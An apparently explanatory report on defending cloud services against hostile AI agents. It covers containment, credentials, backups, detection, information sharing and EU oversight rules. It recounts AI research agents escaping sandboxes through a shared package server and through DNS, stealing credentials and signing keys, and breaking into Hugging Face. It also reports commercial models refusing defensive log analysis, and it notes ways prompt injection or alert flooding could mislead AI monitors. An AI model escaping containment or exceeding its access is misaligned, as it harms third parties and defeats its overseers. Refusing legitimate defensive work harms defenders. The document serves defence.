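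Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping vital records offline. If the hospitals printed each patient's medicines and allergies every six hours, staff would lose at most six hours of changes in an outage. But an intruder may know about the printing. In an example from the same paper, an agent attacking an election reads internal documents, learns that officials print the voter rolls a week before the vote, and deletes the rolls the day before the printing. The hospitals should assume that anyone inside the records system can read an emergency plan stored there. Printing also doesn't protect against unnoticed changes to the records, since the printouts would contain the same errors.

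The documented cases suggest that stolen credentials and the hospital group's own agent are the most likely threats, so the group should address them first. It could move its backups to a separate account and require approval before the booking agent merges records. Separate backups would also help against a hostile state, which is much less likely to attack but could do the most harm. The group should also protect outsiders, because an intruder could use its cloud account to attack someone else, and the attack would appear to come from a hospital.

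Gekker and colleagues warn that threat models can become obsolete as AI improves. The group's decisions can also make them obsolete. If the group let the booking agent renew prescriptions, for example, a mistake that now sends a patient to the wrong appointment could give that patient the wrong medicine.

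## Limiting damage and restoring service

The hospital group can't prevent every attack in its threat model, so it also needs limits on what an intruder or a confused agent can damage, and a plan for restoring the records. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of how it built such limits after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The weaknesses it set out to fix, such as a widely shared credential and an overlooked route to the internet, are common in ordinary cloud accounts.

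### How OpenAI rebuilt its research systems

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, its engineers cut off all outbound network access from the sandboxes. They also blocked the package server that the agents had used to get out, and later removed it from the research systems. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that strict controls came "at the cost of research velocity". Researchers can't work for long under a total block, so the company's permanent plan, published in August, allows some connections and puts several barriers around them.

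The agents had shown that they could break through a single barrier. Two of them took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. On 19 July, others used a recently published Linux flaw to escape the package server's container and reach the machine underneath. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, which are harder to escape than containers because containers share the core of the host's operating system. The company is also adding two separate layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster. However, virtual machines usually need more memory than containers and start more slowly, which matters to a company that launches tens of thousands of agents.

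OpenAI's network controls stopped one agent in July until it went through the package server, which was exempt from them. Security engineer Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic failure of isolation, because the sandboxes were separate but could all reach one shared component with network access. OpenAI's plan denies outbound traffic unless the destination is on an approved list. High-risk jobs may not reach the internet even indirectly, though some can use a tightly controlled service that stores copies of web pages. Other research jobs can fetch live pages only with OpenAI's case-by-case approval. A researcher who needs an unlisted source must wait for approval, and someone has to keep the list up to date.

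Agents had used the shared credential to build their first message board and as a starting point for the June takeover. OpenAI removed it from new jobs on 5 and 6 July, but that alone didn't prevent the later attack on Hugging Face. On 9 July, agents got the rebuilt server to issue anonymous access tokens valid for a year. Removing a shared credential does little if the service also admits users without one. Giving each agent its own credential still helps, because the owner can see which agent did what and block one without stopping the rest. But the owner then has to issue, track and replace thousands of credentials instead of one.

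The last of these changes limits who can alter the network. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create public entry points in OpenAI's cloud account. Under the new plan, technical controls should prevent research jobs and compromised services from changing their own network limits or opening new paths out. A team that needs a new connection has to ask whoever controls the network, which also slows harmless experiments.

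These changes delayed OpenAI's work on new models. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the company slowed model development in August while it overhauled its research systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold after that.

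The new barriers still had gaps. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes how, on 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a weakness in how DNS lookups were filtered. DNS is easy to overlook because even a closed network often needs it for its machines to find each other. OpenAI paused training again. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in October the company stopped giving its most advanced models any internet access during training.

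OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These results suggest that any single barrier may last only until a more capable model arrives. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) similarly concludes that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

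TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists similar incidents, disclosed in July and August, in which models from other developers (Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI) escaped their tests or got into other organisations' systems. In several cases, the model used an opening left by mistake, such as an unintended internet connection. Blocking outbound traffic by default protects against such mistakes because connections stay closed unless someone approves them.

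### What Hugging Face and Amazon changed

To keep other people's agents out, Hugging Face fixed the flaws in how its workers processed datasets, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened its clusters' admission controls, the checks that a new program must pass before a cluster will run it. These checks can reject a program that requests access to the whole machine, like the one that agents started in July. Some legitimate maintenance tools need the same access, so a company that uses these checks has to maintain a list of exceptions and protect it from tampering.

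Amazon says it added numerous safeguards after the Cost Explorer interruption, but it names only one, peer review for production access. Reviewing access is weaker than reviewing each action, because a colleague who agrees that an agent may work on a live system hasn't agreed to let the agent delete it. Reviewing every action would be safer but much slower, especially for an engineer trying to end an outage at night. A company can let engineers skip review in such emergencies, as long as doing so immediately alerts other people.

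### Permissions, approvals and quotas

Least privilege limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential, and a short lifetime limits how long the thief can use it. A credential stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour credential and six months for a one-year token.

Agents can work quickly enough to do serious damage before a short-lived credential expires. The intruder in the Sysdig case copied a database in less than two minutes. Fifteen minutes with an administrator's credential is long enough to create a new administrator whose access never expires, and an intruder at one victim of the s1ngularity attack did this with temporary AWS credentials. Short-lived credentials therefore need narrow permissions too. In particular, an agent's role should not let it grant more permissions to itself or anyone else.

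Short lifetimes also make programs depend on a central service for fresh credentials. If that service fails, the programs stop working one by one as their credentials expire. AWS had a similar problem in October 2025, when its temporary claims on physical machines expired while a database was unreachable. Credentials that last several hours would let programs survive a short failure, but a thief could also use them for several hours. The shorter lifetime is usually better for an agent with wide powers, while a program that can only read a list of free theatre seats can safely have a longer one.

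Deletion should require separate approval because it may be irreversible. The agent can propose a deletion, and another system can carry it out once a person approves. The cloud's permission checks should enforce this rule, since an agent may ignore or misunderstand an instruction in its prompt. The approval request should also show how much would be deleted. If someone at Cloudflare had seen that February's clean-up job was about to withdraw a quarter of its customers' address blocks, they would probably have stopped it.

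Someone who receives 200 approval requests a day will soon approve them without reading them, so a company should let agents delete temporary files freely and require approval only for deleting data that matters. The system can also hide deleted data for a week before removing it, which gives people time to notice a mistake. The company pays for the extra storage, and may need an exception for personal data that the law requires it to erase quickly.

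Quotas protect against an agent that repeats a permitted action too often. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted by TechTarget, warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the problem with further actions based on it. For example, an agent that repairs servers could be limited to three restarts an hour, after which it must ask a person for help.

All the agents together should also have a limit. If 1,200 agents may each send a server 100 requests a minute, they can send 120,000 a minute between them without any agent breaking its own limit. Individual limits work only if each agent has its own credential. Any quota can block honest work on an unusual day. A ticket agent's normal limit may be far too low on the morning when a popular show goes on sale.

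### Cells and spare capacity

Engineers can also limit damage by dividing a service into cells. Each cell is a small, complete copy of the service with its own servers, database and credentials, and it serves only some of the customers. Suppose a company sells tickets for 1,000 theatres and divides the theatres equally among 20 cells. If an agent overloads or destroys one cell, 50 theatres go offline and the other 950 keep selling tickets. The company can also install each update in one cell first and watch for problems.

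Cells help only if trouble in one can't spread to the next. In Microsoft's email outage, automation moved traffic from frozen servers to healthy ones, which then froze too. Strict cells would have left the traffic where it was, and the customers of a failed cell would have had to wait. Each cell also needs its own spare capacity, which makes the system more expensive. The component that directs customers to the right cell must still be shared, so it should be simple and rarely change. An administrator credential that works in every cell would let an attacker who obtained it reach all of them.

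Providers can limit the damage further by giving customers overlapping sets of servers, a method called shuffle sharding. Suppose a provider has eight servers in four fixed pairs. An agent that overloads its own pair takes a quarter of the customers offline. If the provider instead assigns each customer any two of the eight, there are 28 possible pairs. Only the customers with exactly the same pair as the agent, about 3.6% of the total, lose both servers. Another 43% lose one of their two and may notice slower service.

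Static stability, the ability to keep running without the control plane, also requires spare capacity. A company that plans to launch new servers after a failure needs a working control plane to do so, and it may not have one then. With two zones, each must be able to carry the full load, so the company pays for 200% of the capacity it needs at its busiest. With three zones, any two must be able to carry the full load, so each needs capacity for half of it and the total falls to 150%.

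Extra servers sit idle for most of the year, and a small company may reasonably decide that it can't afford them. But a company without them may have to wait a long time to launch new ones after an outage. In October 2025, AWS took 14 hours to get server launches back to normal.

### Backups that no running agent can delete

A backup is a copy made at a particular time and, unlike the live copies in other zones, is not affected by later changes. To survive a takeover, it must be stored where no credential on the running system gives access to it.

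One good arrangement is to keep backups in a separate account that has its own administrators and fetches the copies itself. The backup account can read the main system's data, but the main system holds no credential for the backup account. An intruder who controls the main system can stop new backups or fill them with bad data, but can't alter or delete the old ones. Large cloud providers also offer storage with a retention lock, which in its strictest form prevents even the account's administrators from deleting a copy before a set date. The encryption keys need the same protection, because a backup is useless if an agent deletes the only key that can decrypt it.

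The company also has to decide how long to keep its copies. TechTarget notes that one of Anthropic's incidents remained undetected for months. If an agent quietly alters hospital records for 60 days and the hospital keeps only 30 days of backups, every copy will contain altered records. Keeping daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year would preserve some from before the alterations began. This schedule requires more storage, and a locked copy may also hold personal data that the hospital later has to erase.

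Recovery systems can cause outages. Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, describes an outage on 13 November 2026 at Workday, a provider of personnel and payroll software, that affected more than 10,000 companies. The cause was an unintended connection between Workday's disaster recovery system and its live databases. The barrier between the two systems therefore has to protect the live system as well as the backups. A company should practise restoring its data on isolated machines, which also shows how long restoration takes.

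### Why a shared fault matters more than a second zone

A short calculation shows how much these precautions can matter. A year has 8,760 hours, so a zone that is down 0.1% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. Suppose a service can run in either of two such zones. If they fail independently, both are down together for 0.1% of 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that both zones rely on the same control plane, and that a fault in it takes down the whole service 0.01% of the time:

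| Cause of downtime | Share of the year | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| One zone fails | 0.1% | 8.8 hours |
| Both zones fail independently at the same time | 0.0001% | 32 seconds |
| The shared control plane fails | 0.01% | 53 minutes |

The service keeps running when only one zone fails, so almost all of its downtime comes from the shared fault. A third zone would cut the 32 seconds to almost nothing but leave the shared fault's 53 minutes unchanged. Halving the downtime from the shared fault would save 26 minutes. The assumed 0.01% isn't especially pessimistic. Microsoft's email outage in November 2026 lasted almost 24 hours, as much downtime as a 0.01% rate would produce in 27 years.

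Static stability can remove much of the 53 minutes, but it doesn't help against an agent with administrator credentials, because the control plane carries out the agent's commands in every zone. Zones fail independently when the causes are separate, such as a fire in one building, but a credential that works in every zone is a single cause that can take down all of them. The chance of losing every zone is then at least the chance that an agent misuses the credential, however many zones there are. The shared administrator credential that noze describes at Hugging Face was such a weakness.

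Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an agent deletes the whole service with such a credential, and that rebuilding takes three days. The expected downtime is 1% of 72 hours, or about 43 minutes a year. That average is a little misleading, because most years would have no outage and a bad year would have one lasting three days. But it does show the value of fast recovery, since reducing the rebuilding time to six hours through practice would cut the expected downtime to less than four minutes a year.

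### Is a second provider worth it?

Running a service at two cloud providers protects against faults that affect a whole provider. It also helps if one provider suspends the customer's account, which could happen if agents used that account to attack somebody else. If each provider has a provider-wide fault 0.01% of the time, and these faults are independent, both are down together for about a third of a second a year.

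The real benefit is smaller because a switch still has to direct visitors to the working provider. If that switch and any other shared parts fail 0.005% of the time, the service is down for about 26 minutes a year, so the second provider removes only about half of the original 53 minutes of downtime.

Running a service on two cloud providers is also expensive, because the company pays for duplicate servers and for moving data between the providers. Its engineers have to learn two sets of tools and may have to avoid useful features that only one provider offers. To keep its two databases in sync, the service can wait for both providers to confirm every change, which makes it slower, or continue after one confirms and risk losing the latest changes if that provider fails.

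A second provider also gives attackers more targets. It adds another set of administrator accounts and another set of permission rules to get wrong, and the connection between the two clouds may let an intruder move from one to the other. A deployment tool that can update both clouds may also be able to delete both. At Hugging Face, agents took credentials for several public cloud environments from systems they had already broken into, as OpenAI describes. Having several environments did little to stop intruders who could reach the credentials for them.

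Leaving the public cloud isn't an obvious solution either. Kerravala points out that the outages of November 2026 also hit companies' own data centres and decades-old air traffic equipment. For most small firms, a full duplicate at another provider probably isn't worth the money. The hospital group would do better to keep just a read-only copy of patients' medicine and allergy records at a second provider, with different administrators and no credentials shared with the main system. A bank that must process payments all day has a stronger case for a full duplicate.

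### The order of recovery

After a takeover, defenders should cut off the attacker's access, replace credentials, rebuild from clean copies, check the rebuilt systems and then restore service. The order matters because each step depends on the one before. For example, if defenders issue new credentials while a hostile agent still has access, it may steal those too.

Cutting access means stopping the agents and closing all their routes at nearly the same time. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six programs that agents had started, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. If they had closed these routes slowly, the remaining agents could have used the ones still open to create more. Responders should also preserve logs and disks before wiping anything, as OpenAI did with the package server's storage on 5 July.

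The shutdown mechanism also has to work. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Under OpenAI's August plan, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. A company should test its shutdown regularly on harmless jobs and have an independent second method, such as cutting off the network from outside.

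Replacing credentials includes replacing the keys that create them. On 13 July, agents stole the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign administrator tokens. Six days later, agents in another test found the stolen key in a readable part of the server's storage and used it to make a new administrator token. Deleting their accounts would not have stopped them from making more.

Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew the attack had affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. It used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and find out which credentials the agents had touched, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models had blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before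 an attack. Companies also need a list of where they use each credential, because replacing one breaks every program that still relies on the old one.

Rebuilding a compromised machine is safer than cleaning it, because it is hard to prove that nothing harmful remains. OpenAI started fully rebuilding the affected cluster, its database and its storage. The copies used for rebuilding must be clean. Anyone who rebuilt from the package server's store in July, for example, could have installed the program image that agents had planted there. It can also be hard to tell which backups are old enough to be safe. The earliest known file that agents wrote to the package server dates from 20 April, more than two months before they took the server over.

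Verification should test both whether the service works and whether an attacker can still get in. On 6 July, OpenAI's rebuilt server rejected three requests, which would have made the route to the internet look closed, but agents were soon online again. A better test gives a skilled person or agent the attacker's goal and lets them try any route, as OpenAI did in October. A company must also check that everything it tried to shut down has stopped. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family, but six days later the company found another version still running. A hospital's checks would include comparing some of the restored allergy lists with printed copies or pharmacy records.

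OpenAI's first reopening, on 7 July, came too early because the people leading the response didn't know about the message board. After 20 July, the company restarted one type of work at a time, with separate reviews and limits for each. A hospital could do the same by letting doctors read the restored records first, then change them once the checks are complete. The booking agent should come back last, with permission to propose changes to patient records but not to make them.

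## Detecting hostile agents and sharing warnings

Recovery can't begin until somebody notices the attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were easy to miss at first. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), explains on the website of the training organisation SANS that their early probing produced only weak signals, each too minor to be escalated to a person.

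### How Hugging Face found and reconstructed the break-in

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts and separate real threats from routine noise. It discovered the break-in when this system linked several weak signals, but that was too late to prevent most of the attack. By noze's daily counts, about two-thirds of the actions that investigators later reconstructed took place on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July, and Hugging Face cut the agents off on Monday. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious alarm reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness.

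The AI analysis also rebuilt the timeline and separated real damage from distractions, taking only hours to cover more than 17,000 recorded events. The intruders had encrypted many of their commands but carelessly left the key in their own logs, some of which Hugging Face had retrieved from the Modal customer's container. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that deciphering the commands revealed four times more exposed secrets than the first scan had found. A company that replaced only the credentials found in such a first scan would leave most of the exposed ones working.

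The log also contained signs that the intruder was a machine. Elastic, which sells detection software, notes that the agents repeated actions that had already worked, followed expert moves with malformed commands, and searched for terms from their hacking tests. An investigator can use these signs more safely than an automatic filter can, because a clumsy person makes some of the same mistakes and a better-organised agent would make fewer. Elastic instead recommends building alarms around outcomes that are harder for an intruder to avoid, such as a program reading stored credentials or contacting an unfamiliar address.

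Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* points out that thousands of failed attempts can give an intruder away, but they can also hide the few actions that matter. Lee describes logs full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep inside a system. Hugging Face couldn't tell the test code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

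### Why commercial models refused to help

The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse the log because it contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI had switched off its filters for the tests, so they did not block the attackers.

The refusals quickly became a political issue. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said, "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to supply them. Delangue has a commercial interest in that conclusion because his business depends on open models, but the refusals did happen.

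The providers have a reasonable defence, because they usually can't tell who is asking. The spies of 2025 got Claude's help by posing as defensive testers, and a filter that trusted every self-described defender would let such attackers through. The US government had also pressed the companies to keep these filters strong. In June it used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that users could get around the cyber safeguards on one of them. It also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards. Hugging Face itself says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

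One compromise is for providers to check defenders' identities in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give approved defenders access with fewer restrictions, though PromptArmor notes that these often cover only some of a provider's models. A company that applies during an attack may be approved too late. Lee advises defenders to have a tested model as their fallback rather than rely on an exception process.

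Approval wouldn't keep the log confidential either. The log contained stolen credentials, and Hugging Face avoided sending them to another company by using its own machines. Even a company that expects no refusals therefore has a good reason to choose and test an open-weight model before an attack. A small firm without suitable hardware could ask a security contractor to keep a model ready.

Governments could remove that option. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Nvidia soon launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which more than 40 organisations promised to share open security tools. Platformer considers the alliance mainly a lobbying effort against limits on open models.

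### How small chances of detection add up

In May 2026, two months before the break-in, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) proposed a strategy called detection-in-depth, in which defenders combine many imperfect ways of detecting an attack. They argue that no single tool or company can reliably detect hostile agents, because agents can vary their methods, split their work among providers and attack many targets at once. In 2025, for example, Google found malware that prompted the company's Gemini model every hour to rewrite the malware's code. A tool that looks for known malicious code would struggle to detect it.

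This could work because small chances of detection add up over a long attack. "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, takes 32 steps to complete. If each step carries a 5% chance of detection, an attacker's chance of completing all 32 unseen is 0.95³², or about 19%. If the chance of detection rises to 10% a step, that falls to 0.9³², or about 3.4%.

But agents can try many times. If 100 independent attempts each have a 3.4% chance of finishing unseen, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰⁰, or about 97%:

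| Chance of detection at each step | One attack finishes unseen | At least one of 100 finishes unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | Almost certain |
| 10% | 3.4% | 97% |
| 20% | 0.08% | 8% |

If the attempts come one after another and the first alarm lets every target block the rest, the attacker's chance of success falls back to 3.4%. If all 100 attempts start together, the chance that none sets off an alarm at the first step is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. This assumes that warnings travel instantly and that every target can act on them.

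*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) applies similar reasoning to attackers that learn from failure. In one example, each of 100,000 attackers faces 15 defences. Breaking a defence takes about 20 tries, and each try has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance that any attacker gets through all 15 undetected is below 5%, and doubling the number of defences reduces it to far less than one in a million. But Lohn assumes that attackers won't share what they learn, because defenders might overhear. OpenAI's agents did share their discoveries, so many could skip tries that others had already made.

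The steps of a real attack aren't independent either. A tool that misses one step may miss all the others for the same reason, while a defender who becomes suspicious at one step will look harder at the next. Suppose the defender's tools can't detect the method used in half of all attacks, and have a 20% chance of detecting each step of the other half. The average chance of detection is still 10% per step, but about 50% of attacks now finish undetected instead of 3.4%.

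Attempts by copies of one model also tend to resemble each other. If 100 copies all use the same method in that example, the tools will either miss every copy or catch nearly all of them. The chance that at least one copy finishes undetected is then about 54%, compared with 97% if the attempts were independent. Defenders therefore can't treat 100 copies as 100 separate attackers, or assume that a tool that caught one attack will catch the next.

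The chance of detection also depends on how long each step of an attack takes, according to the model in *Defense in Depth* (2019), which Lohn's paper builds on. If defenders need ten hours on average to discover an intruder, an attacker who spends an hour on each of 32 steps finishes undetected about 4% of the time, while an agent that spends six minutes on each step does so about 73% of the time. To keep the old odds against the faster attacker, defenders must detect it ten times as quickly or slow it down.

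### Identifiers for agents

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose five mechanisms, beginning with identifiers for agents. An agent would present a lasting, cryptographically protected identifier to each service it contacts. The identifier could come with details such as who operates the agent, which model it uses and what it may do. A registry would confirm that the identifier is genuine and has not been cancelled. Companies that provide agents would issue the identifiers, and hospitals, banks and other critical services would require them.

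In their example, a hospital's agent submits an insurance claim and then starts asking for the patient's past records, which is outside its declared task. The insurer blocks the agent, warns other health organisations about the agent's identifier and calls the hospital, which finds that a malicious prompt has hijacked the agent. Without the identifier, the insurer might not have known whom to call.

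Most hostile agents would probably carry no identifier. An attacker who runs an open-weight model has no reason to register it, and an agent that uses an ordinary web browser can look like a human visitor. Other attackers could steal an identifier or keep changing their own. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept most of this and expect identifiers mainly to help defenders separate known agents from unknown traffic and spot legitimate agents that someone has hijacked. In the July attack, the agents reached Hugging Face through another company's container and with other people's credentials, so Hugging Face would probably not have seen an identifier issued by OpenAI.

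A missing identifier is also weak evidence that an agent is hostile while most honest agents lack one. Some honest agents even try to pass for human visitors, as Staufer and colleagues (cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues) found with 6 of the 30 agents they studied. A hospital that blocked everything without an identifier would turn away many harmless programs, so it would do better to limit the speed of unidentified programs and check them more closely.

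Identifiers raise privacy problems too. If every request identifies the person who authorised it, a company could build a detailed record of that person's dealings, and companies could pool their records to track them across services. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Cryptographic methods can prove that an agent has permission without revealing who gave it, but few organisations use them yet.

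There is little evidence that identifiers would help detect attacks. Microsoft already lets administrators monitor identified agents for suspicious behaviour, but this works best within one company's systems. Dozens of incompatible schemes compete elsewhere, and nobody has shown that any of them catches attackers across many organisations.

### Sorting alerts with AI

The second mechanism is AI sorting of alerts, which Hugging Face already used. A model compares each alert with other records and flags those that a person should review. A company's own security team would run the system, usually with software from a security firm or an AI company.

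Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite figures from Tariq and colleagues showing that security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unreviewed. The same figures show that as many as 99% of alerts are false in some workplaces.

False alarms are so common because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. Suppose a company's systems carry out a million harmless actions a day, and its detection tools wrongly flag one in a thousand. A 32-step attack with a 10% chance of detection at each step would produce about three real alarms among 1,000 false ones. Making the tools more sensitive to catch more steps would probably produce more false alarms too.

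AI can reduce this burden, though the evidence comes mostly from controlled tests. In a Cloud Security Alliance benchmark, analysts with AI assistance investigated more accurately and finished 45–61% faster. In an exercise that Mohsin and colleagues describe, an AI system cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes and halved the number of alerts that people had to review.

Halving the number of alerts would help, but the average team in Tariq and colleagues' figures still couldn't review them all. It reviews about 1,480 alerts a day, and halving the daily total of 4,484 would leave 2,242. About 760 would go unread each day unless the AI system also made each review faster.

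An attacker could try to mislead the sorting model through prompt injection, since the logs it reads contain text that the attacker wrote. An attacker could also set off large numbers of harmless alarms to bury the important one. Even without interference, a model rewarded for reducing the number of alerts may start dismissing alerts about real threats. A team can guard against all three problems by having people check a random sample of the dismissed alerts. The team can also expand the system's authority gradually, as analysts did in the exercise, where they first reviewed everything the system produced and later let it handle routine decisions.

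Sorting does not help if nobody then stops the attack, and nobody did after OpenAI's alert in June 2026. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and it pages them at any hour for the most serious alerts. It is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

### Decoys

Defenders can also plant decoys, called honeypots, that no honest user has any reason to touch, such as a fake server, a false patient record or a credential that opens nothing. Anyone who uses one is almost certainly an intruder, or at least has strayed outside their task, so honeypots cause very few false alarms. They can also expose a company's own agents. If the hospital group's booking agent opened a false patient record, the security team would know that something had gone wrong.

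Fake credentials should work especially well, because a thief usually can't tell whether a credential is real without trying it. If an intruder finds 25 credentials, five of them fake, and tries five at random, the chance of triggering at least one alarm is about 71%. The agents in the July attack behaved similarly. One found 14 Hugging Face credentials and checked what they could do before sharing them. Lee recommends that companies use decoys widely, and OpenAI is adding them to its research systems.

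Reworr and Volkov at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, built a decoy that tells AI agents apart from people and simple programs. It shows every visitor a hidden instruction that only a language model is likely to follow, and it measures how quickly the visitor replies. By early 2026 it had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts. Fourteen visitors looked like AI agents, and both tests confirmed three of them.

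This count suggests that fully autonomous attacks were still rare. But the decoy mostly attracted crude scans for easy targets, and it can't detect an agent that a person is directing. The count also predates the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC has seen since September.

Skilled people fall for decoys too. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that all 120 professional testers who explored a network containing decoys interacted with them, including those who had been warned. Agents might be harder to fool, because attackers can tell them to check for signs of a decoy. Once a widely used attack program includes such a check, all its users have it. An agent could also reply more slowly to pass for a person.

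A company can run simple decoys on its own network for a few thousand dollars, while large cloud providers can afford much bigger systems. Amazon's MadPot network, for example, has tens of thousands of decoy sensors. Every decoy needs strict isolation from real systems, or an intruder could use it as a base for attacking them. Decoys that mislead an attacking agent carry extra risks, but decoys that only raise an alarm avoid most of them.

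### A common format for warnings

A company that detects a hostile agent can warn others, but the warnings published so far have often been slow and incomplete. Mittelsteadt and colleagues complain that AI companies name a product without saying which version the attackers used, or leave out details that would help others find the same attacker. They also criticise Anthropic for giving a figure for Claude's share of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign without explaining it.

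One proposal is a standard alert that both people and software could read. The alert would identify the exact model and describe how the attackers directed it, how much it did without human help, what it affected and how to respond. An industry group such as the Agentic AI Foundation could write the first version of the standard quickly, and an established standards body could take over later.

The alert would mainly describe the agent's behaviour, because an agent can change its network address or rewrite its code in seconds. The intruder in the Sysdig case used 11 addresses in 22 seconds, so a list of them would soon have been useless. A description of how the intruder moved from one stored credential to the next would have stayed useful for longer.

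Attackers can also read public alerts and change their behaviour in response. A company could first warn the likely victims privately, but smaller organisations left out of that warning would then learn of the danger last. The standard is still only a proposal, so there is no evidence yet that companies would follow it or that it would stop attacks.

### An exchange between companies

The most ambitious proposal is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, a central body where AI developers and cloud providers would combine what they see. An attacker can divide a task into harmless-looking pieces and give them to different models. Jones and colleagues, whom Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, found that combining two models this way produced malicious code in 43% of cases, compared with 3% when they used the models separately. Neither model's provider would see the whole task, but an exchange might.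 Companies would lead the exchange, preferably with government funding so that it served the public as well as its members.

Two existing programmes suggest that sharing on this scale is possible. The Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to fight fraud, has grown from 40 million to more than 700 million signals, and about 60% of the signals it shares are new to the organisations that receive them. A programme for American electricity companies automatically collects network data from firms that cover about 70% of the North American market. These figures show that companies will take part, but not how many attacks the sharing prevented. Fraud may also be easier to recognise than an agent that keeps changing its methods.

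OpenAI and Hugging Face did not connect their investigations of the July attack until 20 July, when they compared evidence that included the address of OpenAI's package server. If Hugging Face had sent that address to an exchange as soon as it found it, OpenAI might have recognised its own server days earlier.

An exchange could also spread mistakes. The security company Palo Alto Networks describes a case in which attackers fed decoys the web addresses of legitimate security companies, and other defenders then blocked those companies. An exchange should therefore record who supplied each warning and seek a second source before members automatically block anything. Attackers would also have reason to target the exchange, since its records would reveal what defenders can detect. And it would hold little information about an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines, at least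 until the agent interacted with a member's systems.

The most useful records may include users' conversations with AI models. Companies could remove names and send only the details that match a known attack, but this might also remove a clue that connects two cases. They also worry that sharing such records could break privacy or competition law, or reveal business secrets. They may share little unless the law protects companies that share or requires them to report.

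## Laws and public oversight of critical cloud providers

Some laws require companies to report break-ins and outages, and a few let public supervisors inspect the largest cloud providers. Most of these laws put the duty to report on the organisation that is attacked, so they are much harder to apply to an AI laboratory whose agents accidentally attack someone else.

### How the EU decides that a provider is critical

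The European Union supervises cloud providers mainly through a law for the financial industry, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. If a bank rents its computers from Amazon, inspecting the bank reveals little about Amazon's data centres, so DORA lets supervisors examine the supplier too. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that this EU-level oversight applies only to providers authorities designate as critical.

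ESMA's notice *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities chose which technology providers to designate as critical. The authorities collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They then assessed how important each provider was to the financial system, whether firms relied on it for critical work, and how easily firms could replace it. A provider could object in writing before the final decision.

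On 18 November 2025, about four weeks after the AWS outage, the authorities published a list of 19 companies. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services among them. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was on the list. Providers qualify by their importance to finance, so one that every hospital relied on but no bank used would not be listed.

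Under DORA, one of the three authorities leads oversight of each critical provider. It can demand documents, question staff, copy records and enter the provider's premises. It reviews the provider's own security tests but does not attack the systems itself. Instead, supervisors select important financial firms, which must arrange simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years. If a test includes a cloud provider's service, the provider must take part.

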